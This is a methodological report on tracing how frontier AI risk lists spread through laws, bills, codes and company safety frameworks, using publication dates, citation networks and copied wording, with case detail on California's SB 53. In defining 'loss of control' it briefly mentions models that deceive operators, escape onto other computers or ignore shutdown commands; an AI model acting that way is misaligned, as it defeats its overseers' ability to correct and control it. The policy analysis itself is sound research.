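# Tracing how AI risk categories spread through citations and copied wording

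## What is being traced, and what would show that it spread?

Since 2023, governments, international bodies and AI companies have published many documents on how to govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The documents differ in form and legal force, but many single out the same three dangers: a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, it might carry out or assist a serious cyberattack, or people might lose control of it. Political scientists who study how policies spread between governments have methods for tracing how a list like this spreads. Three of these methods use only the documents: ordering them by date, mapping which ones cite which, and searching for recurring wording.

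The route matters because it affects how much weight the agreement deserves. If twelve drafting teams each weighed the evidence and arrived at the same three dangers, their agreement counts as twelve judgements, but if eleven of them copied the twelfth, it counts as something closer to one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, saw a consensus emerging on several risks, including CBRN and advanced cyber threats, in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). That consensus could have come from independent judgement or from copying.

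### The list and the documents that carry it

Microsoft's policy for its most advanced models has one of the shorter versions of the list: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy, which for Microsoft includes AI research and development. This summary comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England.

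AI risk categories can spread through any law, bill, executive order, code of practice, voluntary commitment, official report or company policy that sets out how to govern AI. This report calls all of these *instruments*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law, while the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers made a voluntary commitment to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will test for and respond to severe risks from its own models.

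The list varies slightly between kinds of instrument. In the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 summit, the corresponding phrases are misuse, issues of control, and cybersecurity. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories of the EU Code must always treat the usual three risks and harmful manipulation as systemic. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American frontier AI bills and finds CBRN, cyberattack and serious crimes committed with minimal human control in all of them, and loss of control in most.

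Bengio and colleagues found that most company frameworks concentrate on CBRN threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. Only a minority cover harms such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery also receive less emphasis, despite their prominence. Tracing how this list of three priorities spread therefore also means tracing how its omissions spread.

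"Most" hides a good deal of variety, especially in the third item. Bengio and colleagues list the risks that twelve developers cover, and the entries nearest to loss of control sort roughly like this:

| Nearest entry to "loss of control" | Developers |
|---|---|
| Loss of control, in those words | xAI, Naver |
| Advanced autonomy, autonomous operation, or autonomous replication | Microsoft, G42, Magic |
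| Misalignment or instrumental reasoning | Google DeepMind |
| Automated AI research or self-improvement | OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon |
| No comparable entry | Meta, NVIDIA, Cohere |

The weapons item varies too. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include weapons of some sort, but only six cover the full CBRN set, and the other five stop at biological or chemical ones. If the three-part list must include all of CBRN, cyberattack and the exact words "loss of control", it appears only in xAI's framework. If any biological or chemical entry counts as the weapons item, and any entry about autonomy, misalignment or automated research counts as loss of control, it appears in eight. Including automated research is arguable, because it could be a route to losing control or a separate worry about the speed of progress. Anyone who claims that the list has spread has to settle such questions before counting.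 The counts can also change as developers revise their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could retrieve, and six of these twelve developers have issued a new one in 2026.

### Four claims that come apart

If two instruments both include cyberattack, a reader might conclude that they name the same risk, that they use the same words, that one cites the other, or that one influenced the other. These claims are different but easy to confuse. Some invented pairs show how they differ.

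A bill requires developers to "test whether the model could help a user grow a dangerous pathogen", and a company policy has a section headed "biological uplift". The two texts name the same risk but share no phrase, so their wording is no evidence that either drafter had read the other's text.

Two state bills might both cover "an attack on computer systems that disables an essential public service" without either one citing or mentioning the other. The second sponsor may have copied the first, or a campaign group may have sent the same draft to both.

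In a third pair, a regulator finishes a chapter on cyberattack in March. A scientific panel publishes a report on the subject in April, and in May the regulator adds a footnote citing it and publishes the chapter. The citation is genuine, but the chapter's text would have been the same without the panel's report.

One text can influence another without leaving any of these marks. For example, a ministry official might read a neighbouring country's law, notice that it covers cyberattack, decide that the national cyber agency already handles cyberattacks, and remove that category from the ministry's own draft. The neighbour's law would have changed the draft, but the two texts would have less in common, and no footnote would explain why.

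A document can cite a framework without adopting its risk categories. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites company safety frameworks as important reference points but sorts risks into five groups of its own, including information integrity and "social cognition and structural risks". Documents can also use the same words for different risks. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo (2026) compares how the United States, the EU and China treat AI as a security matter, and argues that coordination fails because they lack a shared object of reference, rather than because their values differ. If Guo is right, two governments could both write "AI safety" and mean different things.

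Even the weakest claim, that two documents cover the same topics, requires judgement. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, had five language models compare the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other policy documents. The models scored similarity from 0 to 5 under each of fifteen headings. Three AI safety researchers then scored two of the pairs by hand. The researchers mostly agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average, a large gap on a six-point scale.

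### What it would mean for the list to spread

*Convergence* is growing similarity between instruments, whatever the cause. *Diffusion* occurs when one body's choice changes the chance that another body makes the same choice. Convergence can happen without diffusion, for instance when several governments react separately to the same alarming test result.

A *common source* is an earlier text or adviser that two similar instruments both drew on, so neither need have drawn on the other. Model bills are the standard example in American politics. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes the usual research method of collecting the drafts that advocacy organisations write for legislators and searching state bills for their language. In such a case, the language spreads from the organisation to each state, so it would be a mistake to draw an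 arrow from one state to another.

*Influence* is a causal claim about a particular pair of instruments, that the later one would have read differently without the earlier one. It is harder to establish than diffusion. Suppose 90 out of 100 ministries would list cyberattack whatever anyone else did, and a neighbour's law leads 5 more to list it and none to leave it out. Diffusion has occurred, since the chance of listing cyberattack has risen from 90 to 95 per cent. But the law made the difference for only 5 of the 95 ministries that now list it, so for one picked at random the odds are 18 to 1 against influence. These odds get worse the more obvious a risk is to any competent drafter, and cyberattack is fairly obvious.

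### What dates, citations and wording record

Publication dates are mainly useful for ruling out sources. The Frontier Model Forum published its list of risks on 18 June 2025. OpenAI's framework of 15 April and Anthropic's of 14 May were already public, so neither company can have taken its list from the published report. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind issued versions of their frameworks between July and September, so they could have drawn on the report, but the dates alone don't show whether they did. Publication dates also don't show who saw an unpublished draft.

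Citations record what drafters chose to credit. In a neighbouring field, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, studied the guidance that education departments in 35 US states and Puerto Rico have issued on AI in schools. They found 61 citations from one department to another. Of these, 53 only pointed readers to the other department's work, in a footnote or a list of resources. In the other 8, the citing department took something specific and acknowledged it. Publishing early didn't guarantee citations. California published second, in September 2023, but only four states cite it, while Washington published four months later and is among the most cited.

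A citation map also has gaps that depend on how it was built. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) explains that Overton, a large database of policy documents, finds links by matching the references in a document's text to other documents it has indexed. A reference to a source outside the index produces no link. Company frameworks yield few links because their drafters cite little. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a comparison by the Oxford AI Governance Institute, which found that the frameworks increasingly share a structure but generally do not refer to the wider literature on risk management.

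Shared wording can reveal borrowing that nobody credited. Utah's school guidance adapts a template from TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, but cites no other state, so a map of state-to-state citations would make Utah appear to have worked alone. West Virginia adapted the same template and Wyoming used it word for word, so the three states' texts could be similar even if none of them had read the others'. Memon and colleagues compared every state's guidance with TeachAI's and counted 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. Because these phrases overlap, a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, and about 69 such passages would produce the whole total.

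Shared wording is also an imperfect sign of spread. A thorough paraphrase can leave no shared phrase to find. Matches in boilerplate, the stock language that recurs across legal drafting, are very weak evidence that one text drew on another. Even when a sentence was copied, the match alone doesn't show which text came first.

All three traces reveal little about the people involved. Eight of the twelve developers whose frameworks Bengio and colleagues summarise are also listed as industry reviewers in the acknowledgements of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their staff had an opportunity to shape the report's account of risk and to bring ideas from its drafts back to their own policies. Dates, citations and matching phrases would not show whether they did either.

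### How much direct evidence exists

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have collected the frontier AI laws, codes, official reports and company policies and used citation analysis or text matching to trace the catastrophic-risk list across them. Some individual links are documented. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration when they explain why their report concentrates on risks at the frontier, although they also credit the narrower scope to extensive consultation. A definition that recurs in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois offers a firmer test of whether the categories spread.

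The closest studies cover other material or address a different question. Memon and colleagues use both citations and copied wording, but they study school guidance. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University searched 1,804 US bills on AI and automated decisions for language that passes from bill to bill, but that collection covers AI legislation in general. Semitsu and colleagues compare AI safety documents, but they score how similar the contents are and do not test for copying.

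Zhu comes closest to this subject with a line-by-line comparison of frontier safety frameworks, but he compares each company's framework only with its own earlier versions. He notes in passing one case of wording that moved from a law into a company document. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog, with justifications, within thirty days of any material update, and the wording follows California's statute almost verbatim. It is easy to accept that the statute influenced this wording, since it imposes the same deadline on large developers. However, the borrowed clause covers the publication of revisions and does not include any risk.

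## Which documents, versions and dates does a timeline need?

The list of risks is harder to put in chronological order than Anthropic's thirty-day clause, because bills go through many versions before they become law, governments negotiate declarations in private, and companies rewrite their policies. Researchers have to work out the order of the versions before text matching is much use.

To build a timeline, researchers first set a rule for which instruments to include and decide whether to date documents, versions or clauses. They then record every dated version and log where each risk category and distinctive phrase first appears.

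### Choosing the instruments

A team should decide which documents to include before searching them for the list of risks it is tracing. If it collects only documents that name CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, the list will seem to have spread everywhere, because documents without it were left out. A better rule might include every bill, law, executive order, declaration, code and company policy published between July 2023 and June 2026 that sets duties or commitments for developers of frontier AI, whether or not it names any particular risk.

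A rule for selecting documents can suit one question and be wrong for another. CSIS compared nine frameworks, only one of which came from a single company, a proposal Anthropic wrote to inform the debate over state bills. That selection is reasonable for comparing legislation. But a timeline of the same nine could not show a safety framework from OpenAI or Google DeepMind as a source, however early it was. A start date also excludes possible sources, so the oldest document in a collection looks like the origin of whatever it contains.

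Vetoed, repealed and abandoned texts belong in the collection too, because anyone drafting a new text can still read them. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025, but AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, rightly keeps an entry for it, marked as defunct, under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some tasks in Trump's own AI order of June 2026 are similar to tasks in Biden's.

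### Documents, versions and clauses

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act began as a bill called SB 53, and its history shows why a timeline needs more than one date per document. PRIA's *California SB 53*, a page on a commercial bill-tracking site, lists ten dated texts: the bill as introduced, seven amended versions, the enrolled text (the final wording that both chambers passed) and the chaptered text (the wording that became law). State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Either date would be wrong for the act's main duties on frontier developers, because Wiener proposed the transparency requirements as amendments in the second week of July, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) reported in *The State of State AI Law*.

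The bill kept changing after that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published analyses for its hearings on 16 July and 11 September. Together, the analyses show how much three of the texts differ.

| | Text of 8 July | Text of 17 July | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Deaths or serious injuries needed for a "catastrophic" risk | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
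| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | No threshold | Over $100 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Cyberattack | The model conducts or assists one | The model conducts or assists one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |

The last row concerns the risk list. A model that helps a criminal gang break into a hospital's computers fits the July wording but not the September wording, at least while the gang is directing the model. A researcher who records only that SB 53 "covers cyberattack" will miss this change, and one who compares another state's bill with the wrong version may overlook copied wording or mistakenly conclude that wording was copied.

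Even a single version can contain more than one list. The general policy section of Biden's order mentions biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as pressing security risks, but not loss of control. A fuller list appears in a definition several pages later. It is therefore safest for a timeline to record individual clauses, each with its version and that version's date.

Each version may need separate dates for agreement on the text, first public release, signing or adoption, entry into force, and withdrawal. AGORA labels one entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That is more precise than the bill number alone, but four of the ten texts on PRIA's list have September dates.

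### Logging first appearances

A clause's first appearance is best recorded as two dates, those of the last text without it and the first text with it. For the audit duty in SB 53, the dates are 8 July and 17 July 2025. If versions are missing from the collection, the gap between the dates widens, so the log shows how uncertain the dating is. The 8 July text already contains all three parts of SB 53's risk list, so it gives only the later date for that list. The bill had four earlier texts, and the list could have entered with any of them.

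A timeline needs separate logs for categories and phrases. The category "loss of control" covers a model that deceives its operators, one that escapes onto other computers, and one that ignores a shutdown command. A phrase such as "evade the control of its large developer or user", from the July text of SB 53, is far narrower. The category log shows when an idea was available, and the phrase log helps identify which text a later drafter used.

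The candidates for the list's first appearances line up roughly as follows.

| Date | Instrument | Parts of the list | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments; early company frameworks | Possible earlier versions of the list | Voluntary from the start |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, evasion of human control | Rescinded 20 January 2025 |
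| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Misuse, cybersecurity, issues of control | Non-binding |
| February 2024 | California SB 1047 | CBRN weapons and cyberattack, but not loss of control | Vetoed September 2024 |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Severe risks, with details left to company frameworks | Voluntary |
| March 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, as introduced | CBRN weapons and serious crimes by a model; loss of control only after a later amendment | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed March 2026 |
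| By 8 July 2025 | California SB 53 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, evasion of control | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The same three, plus harmful manipulation | Voluntary |
| By June 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Approved |

Some entries rest on better evidence than others. The wording of Executive Order 14110 comes from the order itself, and the SB 53 entry comes from official analyses that reproduce or summarise the bill's text. The risk entries for SB 1047, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 depend on CSIS's comparison, which covers the bills' contents well but dates some changes too late. For example, CSIS places the cut from 100 deaths to 50 in SB 53's enrolled text, but the change already appears among the agreed amendments in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's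 analysis for the July hearing. The entries that depend on CSIS are therefore provisional until someone has read each version of those bills.

### Executive Order 14110 as a possible ancestor

The best-documented early candidate is the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) prints in full. The model must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and be usable across many contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

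The October 2023 definition gives three examples of such tasks in a single sentence: making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons; enabling powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; and evading human control or oversight through deception. The words "such as" introduce the examples, so the list is not exhaustive. Any later drafters who turned it into a closed list would have made that change themselves.

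CSIS calls the order the first internationally influential document on frontier AI governance, partly because of its computing threshold. Most of the state bills still use the threshold as a reference point, and it became a benchmark for negotiators of the EU's AI Act. That is decent evidence that drafters had read the order, but it doesn't show that they took the list of risks from it, because they could have adopted the threshold without the list.

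The list may not have begun with the order. The White House had obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, and Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. If either document set out the same three dangers, the companies may have supplied the list to the government, and the order would then have passed it on to later drafters. The log needs the original texts of both documents, since the current versions could include risks that the companies added later.

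### The audit duty that came and went

The final text of SB 53 doesn't show how its third-party evaluation duty changed as the bill was amended. Under the 8 July version, developers only had to describe how they would use outside assessors. Phillips-Robins and Singer correctly reported two days later that the bill required no external audit. On 16 July the Assembly committee added an audit requirement and approved the bill, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that day. From 2030, large developers would have to undergo an annual independent audit of whether they were following their own safety protocols. The committee chose the late start to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

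By 5 September, the bill no longer contained the duty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), which covers that day's text, lists its removal first among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The duty was therefore in the bill for at most fifty days. CSIS dates the removal to the enrolled text, but it happened earlier.

Illinois's drafters were not the first to write down a compulsory evaluation duty, though a study of final texts alone might suggest they were, because it would find one in Illinois SB 315 and none in California's law. California's vetoed SB 1047 had included an audit duty, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill, *SB 1047*, mentions a proposed start in 2028. Michigan's frontier AI bill also had an audit duty when its sponsor introduced it in late June 2025. Illinois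 may have drawn on one or both of these bills, or on neither.

In the July analysis, the California committee described third-party audits as arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had just passed. It also cited that act's passage as one sign of how important auditing could be. But the act as passed seems to have contained no audit duty. Phillips-Robins and Singer found none in it that July, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that an earlier amendment had removed it. The committee's footnote links to a lettered print of the New York bill, "amendment A", so its staff may have been reading a superseded text. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* also listed audits among the act's requirements.

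If that reading is correct, California legislators strengthened their bill partly on the example of a clause New York had already deleted. The committee had other reasons, chiefly the recommendations of an expert group Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047, so the New York example may have made little difference. Still, California's drafters used New York's clause as an argument in an official document. The clause appears in neither state's final law, so someone comparing enacted statutes would have no reason to look for the connection.

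The revenue threshold can be traced in a similar way. When the committee limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, it noted in its analysis that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in a proposal, which was published on 7 July, nine days before the hearing. By 5 September the threshold was $500 million, so the bill no longer contained the figure that linked it to Anthropic's proposal.

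### Dates that mislead

Researchers often use publication dates in place of drafting dates because they are easier to find. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register printed it on 1 November, the day governments issued the Bletchley Declaration. The order therefore comes two days before the declaration or on the same day, depending on which date a researcher records. Neither date is much evidence of influence, because the declaration's negotiators must have settled most of their wording before they could have read the published order. US and British officials could, however, have exchanged drafts.

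The usual mistake with bills is to date them by their signature. Newsom signed SB 53 eighty-three days after the July text became public. If a company had copied the July definition into a policy in August, a timeline that used the signature date would put the company's policy first and wrongly show the state copying the company.

Secondary sources add mistakes of their own. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the bill passed on 17 September. LegiScan's history dates the final vote to 13 September, and PRIA dates the enrolled text to the 17th, which probably explains the error. LegiScan also lists the same Senate vote under both 12 and 13 September. An error of one to four days will rarely matter between 2023 and 2025, but it can in July and September 2025, when the bill changed twice within days.

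Unpublished drafts are a bigger problem. The order that Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. People who saw those drafts could have copied the longer period into a bill or a company policy, and an archive of signed orders would not show where it came from. In New York, the governor and the RAISE Act's sponsor agreed on changes to the act before she signed it in December 2025, but legislators introduced the text of those changes only in January. For several weeks, the public record therefore held a text that the sponsor had already agreed to replace. *The new frontier* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) dates the amendment's signature to March.

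Consultations sometimes reveal this hidden period. California's expert group took public comments on a draft of its report in March 2025 and published the final version in June. A timeline that includes only the June report dates its ideas three months too late and understates how long they had to reach the July text of SB 53.

A timeline that includes only the texts that lasted has survivorship bias. MultiState counted well over 1,000 AI bills introduced in American states in 2025 and more than 100 laws enacted, so a collection of enacted laws would leave out roughly nine in ten of the year's texts. Removing instruments that are no longer in force would leave out still more. Without Biden's Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047, SB 53 looks like the start of the US timeline. CSIS says that SB 53 was the first to add loss of control, which is true among the state bills it compared, but Biden's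 order had included the evasion of human control almost two years earlier.

### How long each text had to be copied

Older texts have had more time to be copied, so comparing raw counts of borrowing is unfair to newer ones. A text's *exposure time* is the time from its first availability to the end of the study. Suppose a study ends in September 2026 and finds seven later documents that borrow from an order published in October 2023, and four that borrow from a law published in September 2025. The order has more borrowings but a lower monthly rate, with 0.2 a month over about 35 months of exposure, compared with 0.33 a month over 12 months for the law.

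Months are a crude measure, because drafting comes in waves. As MultiState notes, 46 state legislatures were due to hold sessions in 2026. A text published in December 2025 reached their members just as they were preparing bills, while a text published at the end of a session might wait half a year for its next readers. Counting the later documents that could have borrowed from a source gives a better denominator:

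*borrowing rate = later documents that borrow from the source ÷ later documents that could have borrowed from it*

If six of 120 later bills copy from one text and four of 40 copy from another, the rates are 5 and 10 per cent, so the second text has spread more readily despite having fewer copies. The denominators depend on the inclusion rule, because a researcher who has collected only documents that contain the list cannot count those whose drafters could have used it but didn't.

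Another option is to give every text the same window, such as its first twelve months, but this excludes texts too recent to have completed it. SB 53 completed its first year as law on 29 September 2026, but New York's amendment, signed in March, won't until 2027. A low count for a recent law may mean only that other drafters haven't had time to use it.

People can still read a clause after it is deleted from a bill, because old versions stay online. SB 53's audit duty was in the bill for about seven weeks, but a legislator in another state can still find it. The California committee apparently used an outdated New York text, which suggests that lawmakers do draw on old versions.

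### What "earlier" can establish

One text can influence another only if some version of the first reached the second text's drafters before they settled their wording. Public dates are only a guide to when that happened. A report published in June can influence a law signed in May if the law's drafters saw the report in March.

An earlier date is never enough to show that one document influenced another. Executive Order 14110 came twenty months before the July text of SB 53, and both include CBRN weapons, cyber operations and a model that evades control. The simplest explanation is that the list passed from the order to SB 1047 and then to SB 53, since Scott Wiener wrote both bills. But on CSIS's reading, SB 1047 did not cover loss of control, so if the list took that route, its third item was dropped in 2024 and restored in 2025. The dates are consistent with Wiener's team going back to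 the order, taking the idea from company frameworks or the California expert group, or adding it because they had come to worry about it themselves.

Shared advisers make the order of publication even less informative. CSIS argues that the American and European frameworks developed together between late 2023 and 2025, through overlapping groups of companies, academics and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of another group on the Code and co-wrote the California expert report. Either of them could have brought the same idea to Brussels and Sacramento, and when each government published it would depend mainly on the legislative calendar.

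Drafters sometimes name their sources. In its July analysis, the California committee wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the expert group's report. The passage is about how to decide which developers the bill covers and does not mention Executive Order 14110.

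## How is a citation network built, and what have such networks shown?

When the California committee credited SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the expert group's report, it recorded where part of one bill came from. A *citation network* maps such credits across a set of documents. Each document is a point, with an arrow to every document it cites. The map can show that most drafters cite the same two or three texts, or that two instruments that don't cite each other both cite the same report.

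Memon and colleagues' study of AI guidance for schools is the closest working model for a map of frontier AI instruments, and they describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. The 36 documents they studied run to 1,539 pages, and they traced 5,351 references to 328 different sources.

### Turning text into arrows

A search for citations in policy documents needs to cover several forms. Zheng and Liu (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Distributional Characteristics of Policy Citation Behaviors*, sampled 200 climate policy documents, obtained 181, and found six forms of citation in them: footnotes, endnotes, bibliographies, author-and-date references in the text, captions under charts or tables, and hyperlinks. Governments mainly use footnotes and hyperlinks, while think tanks prefer bibliographies and references in the text, so a program that reads only bibliographies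 would miss much of what governments cite.

Memon and colleagues extracted the text and hyperlinks from each document and ran three searches, one for hyperlinks and printed web addresses, one for the names and abbreviations of organisations, frameworks and laws, and one for the names of other states. Of the final pairings of a state with a source, 35.5 per cent turned up only through a web link and 28.8 per cent only through a name.

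The results then need merging, because drafters call the same source by different names. "SB 53", "the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" and "California's frontier AI law" all mean one statute, and a program that treats them as three will make a widely cited law look like three rarely cited ones. Company safety frameworks are harder to catch. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that companies also call them preparedness frameworks, responsible scaling policies and several other names, so a search for "safety framework" would miss some.

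To handle variant names, Memon and colleagues built a dictionary of 122 entries, most of which list a source's websites, its names in running text and its sector. They also had to avoid false matches, because "West Virginia" contains "Virginia" and "Washington" may be a state, a city or a newspaper. Mentions of Google in school guidance usually refer to a product, so they counted a company only when a word such as "report" or "policy" appeared within 70 characters of its name. Anyone mapping frontier AI documents would need a stricter rule, since "Anthropic" in a government report could refer to the company, one of its models or its safety policy.

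This cleaning removed 1,387 of the 6,738 raw matches, about a fifth. Most were links to a state's own website, and the rest were file hosts, social media and AI products named as examples. The researchers then merged the remaining matches into 898 pairs of a state and a source. They counted each pair once, however often the source came up, because the documents range from 2 to 408 pages and counting repeated mentions would have given the long ones more weight. They describe an accuracy check on 150 pairs but don't report how many passed, so the error rate of the matching is unknown.

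In a citation network, an arrow points from the citing document to the cited one, so any idea that travelled between them went the other way. Each arrow also belongs to a particular version of the citing document. North Carolina and Washington both first published guidance in January 2024, but the North Carolina edition in the study dates from August 2026 and builds on a model from Washington's guidance. A map that used North Carolina's original date would make the two documents look simultaneous and the borrowing hard to explain.

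### Recording what each citation does

An arrow alone doesn't show why a drafter cited something. A document can *adopt* part of a source by taking over its wording, template or specific idea and saying so. It can also cite a source to *support* a claim, *list* it as further reading, or *dispute* it. Stelling and colleagues cite the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies to grade them against 65 criteria, and the median score is 18 per cent. If we only counted arrows, these twelve citations would look like endorsements.

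To sort the citations between states, one member of Memon's team read the passages behind all 65 candidates and rejected four, leaving 61. The coder rejected Minnesota's mentions of California and Virginia, for example, because they appeared only in a description of another organisation's review of state guidance. The coding scheme allowed for seven uses, including comparing two states' approaches and recommending that readers follow another state, but the coder found only three: entries in footnotes or reference lists, items in lists of resources, and adaptations of another state's material. The scheme had no category for disputes. A map of school guidance probably doesn't need one, but a map of frontier AI documents would, because legislators, companies and campaigners often cite each other to disagree.

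### What the counts measure

*In-degree* is the number of documents in the collection that cite a given document. Like raw counts of borrowing, it favours older texts, because more documents have been published since then that could cite them. Suppose that six of the twelve documents published after law A cite it, and two of the three published after law B cite law B. Law A has the higher in-degree, but law B has the higher citation rate, at 2/3 (0.67) compared with 6/12 (0.50).

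The rate for B is also much less reliable. If one drafter had left out a footnote, B's rate would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.33, but A's only from 0.50 to 0.42. With numbers this small, a researcher should report the counts alongside the rates and be cautious about ranking one above the other.

Two documents are *co-cited* when a later document cites both, even if neither cites the other. If five reports each cite Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley Declaration, those two texts have a co-citation count of five. The count shows that later writers associate the two texts, and it can keep rising for years. It is not evidence that the drafters of either text had seen the other.

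*Bibliographic coupling* occurs when two documents cite the same source, and researchers usually measure it by counting the shared sources. Since a finished document's references don't change, they can measure coupling on the day the document comes out, before anyone has cited it. Coupling is also more useful for finding a common source, because it shows that two teams of drafters credited the same material.

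Long reference lists overlap more by chance, so researchers often divide the number of shared sources by the number of different sources that the two documents cite between them:

*Jaccard similarity = sources that both documents cite ÷ sources that either document cites*

If one document cites ten sources, another cites eight, and they share three, they cite 10 + 8 − 3 = 15 different sources between them. Their Jaccard similarity is 3/15, or 0.20. If they had 100 and 80 references and still shared only three, it would be 3/177, or about 0.02. The measure gives every source equal weight, which is a drawback for tracing. Two bills that cite the same obscure memo are probably connected, while two that cite the same major federal statute may be otherwise unrelated.

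Researchers can follow an idea through a longer chain of citations with *main path analysis*. The method is common in studies of science and technology but rare for policy documents, to which *Tracing policy diffusion* (2023) applies it. It scores each arrow by the number of routes that use it between the newest documents and the oldest. Suppose a bill cites a 2023 order, a report cites the bill, and two new laws cite the report. A third law cites the order directly. Three routes lead from the laws back to the order, and two of them pass through the report and the bill. The arrows from report to bill and from bill to order therefore score 2, the others score 1, and the main path runs through the report and the bill.

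*A citation-based research framework for exploring policy diffusion* (Ba, Ma and colleagues, 2023) similarly used citations to study how China's new energy policies spread. The links in any such chain may concern different topics. In the example, the report might cite the bill for its whistleblower rules, while the new laws cite the report for its chapter on biological weapons. The citations would then connect the bill to the new laws even though no single idea had passed from one to the other. A map of how risk categories spread therefore needs to record the subject of the passage containing each citation.

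### What the school-guidance network shows

Memon and colleagues found 61 citations among the 36 documents, out of 1,260 possible links from one document to another. Twenty-one documents cite at least one other state, and the other 15 cite none. Of the 61 citations, 49 go to another state's AI guidance and 12 go to other resources, such as policy templates.

Oregon, North Carolina and Washington were among the first to publish and are among the most cited. Publishing early evidently helps, but California also published early, and only 4 of the other 35 documents cite it. Memon and colleagues don't explain why.

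At least four of the eight adoptions credit Washington, those in the guidance of North Carolina, Ohio, Wisconsin and Wyoming. The study's first author helped write Washington's guidance, as the paper discloses. On a second reading, the coder reclassified two citations of Washington as adoptions. The wording supports those decisions, since Wisconsin describes its material as "borrowed from" Washington and Wyoming uses "As adapted from". Still, these two decisions by one coder raised the total from six to eight, so relying heavily on the exact number would be unwise.

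States turn to outside organisations far more often than to one another. The median document cites 19 sources, and five sources appear in at least half of the documents:

| Source | What it is | Documents that cite it (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| FERPA | Federal law on the privacy of student records | 29 |
| TeachAI | Nonprofit initiative that publishes a guidance template | 28 |
| US Department of Education | Federal agency | 28 |
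| COPPA | Federal law on children's online privacy | 27 |
| ISTE | Professional association for education technology | 20 |

Beyond these, the lists have little in common. Of the 328 sources, 219 (two-thirds) appear in just one state's document, and no framework written specifically for AI appears in more than eight documents. The average Jaccard similarity across all 630 pairs of documents is 0.13, which is roughly what two states with the median 19 sources each would have if they shared four or five. Based on the counts in the table, an average pair shares about 2.7 of those five sources, so a good part of the overlap comes from privacy law, a federal agency and two national organisations.

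Memon and colleagues found that pairs of states in the same census region were no more alike than pairs from different regions. The difference in similarity was −0.005, well within the range expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the region labels 2,000 times. If states had mostly been copying their neighbours' citations, pairs in the same region should have been more alike.

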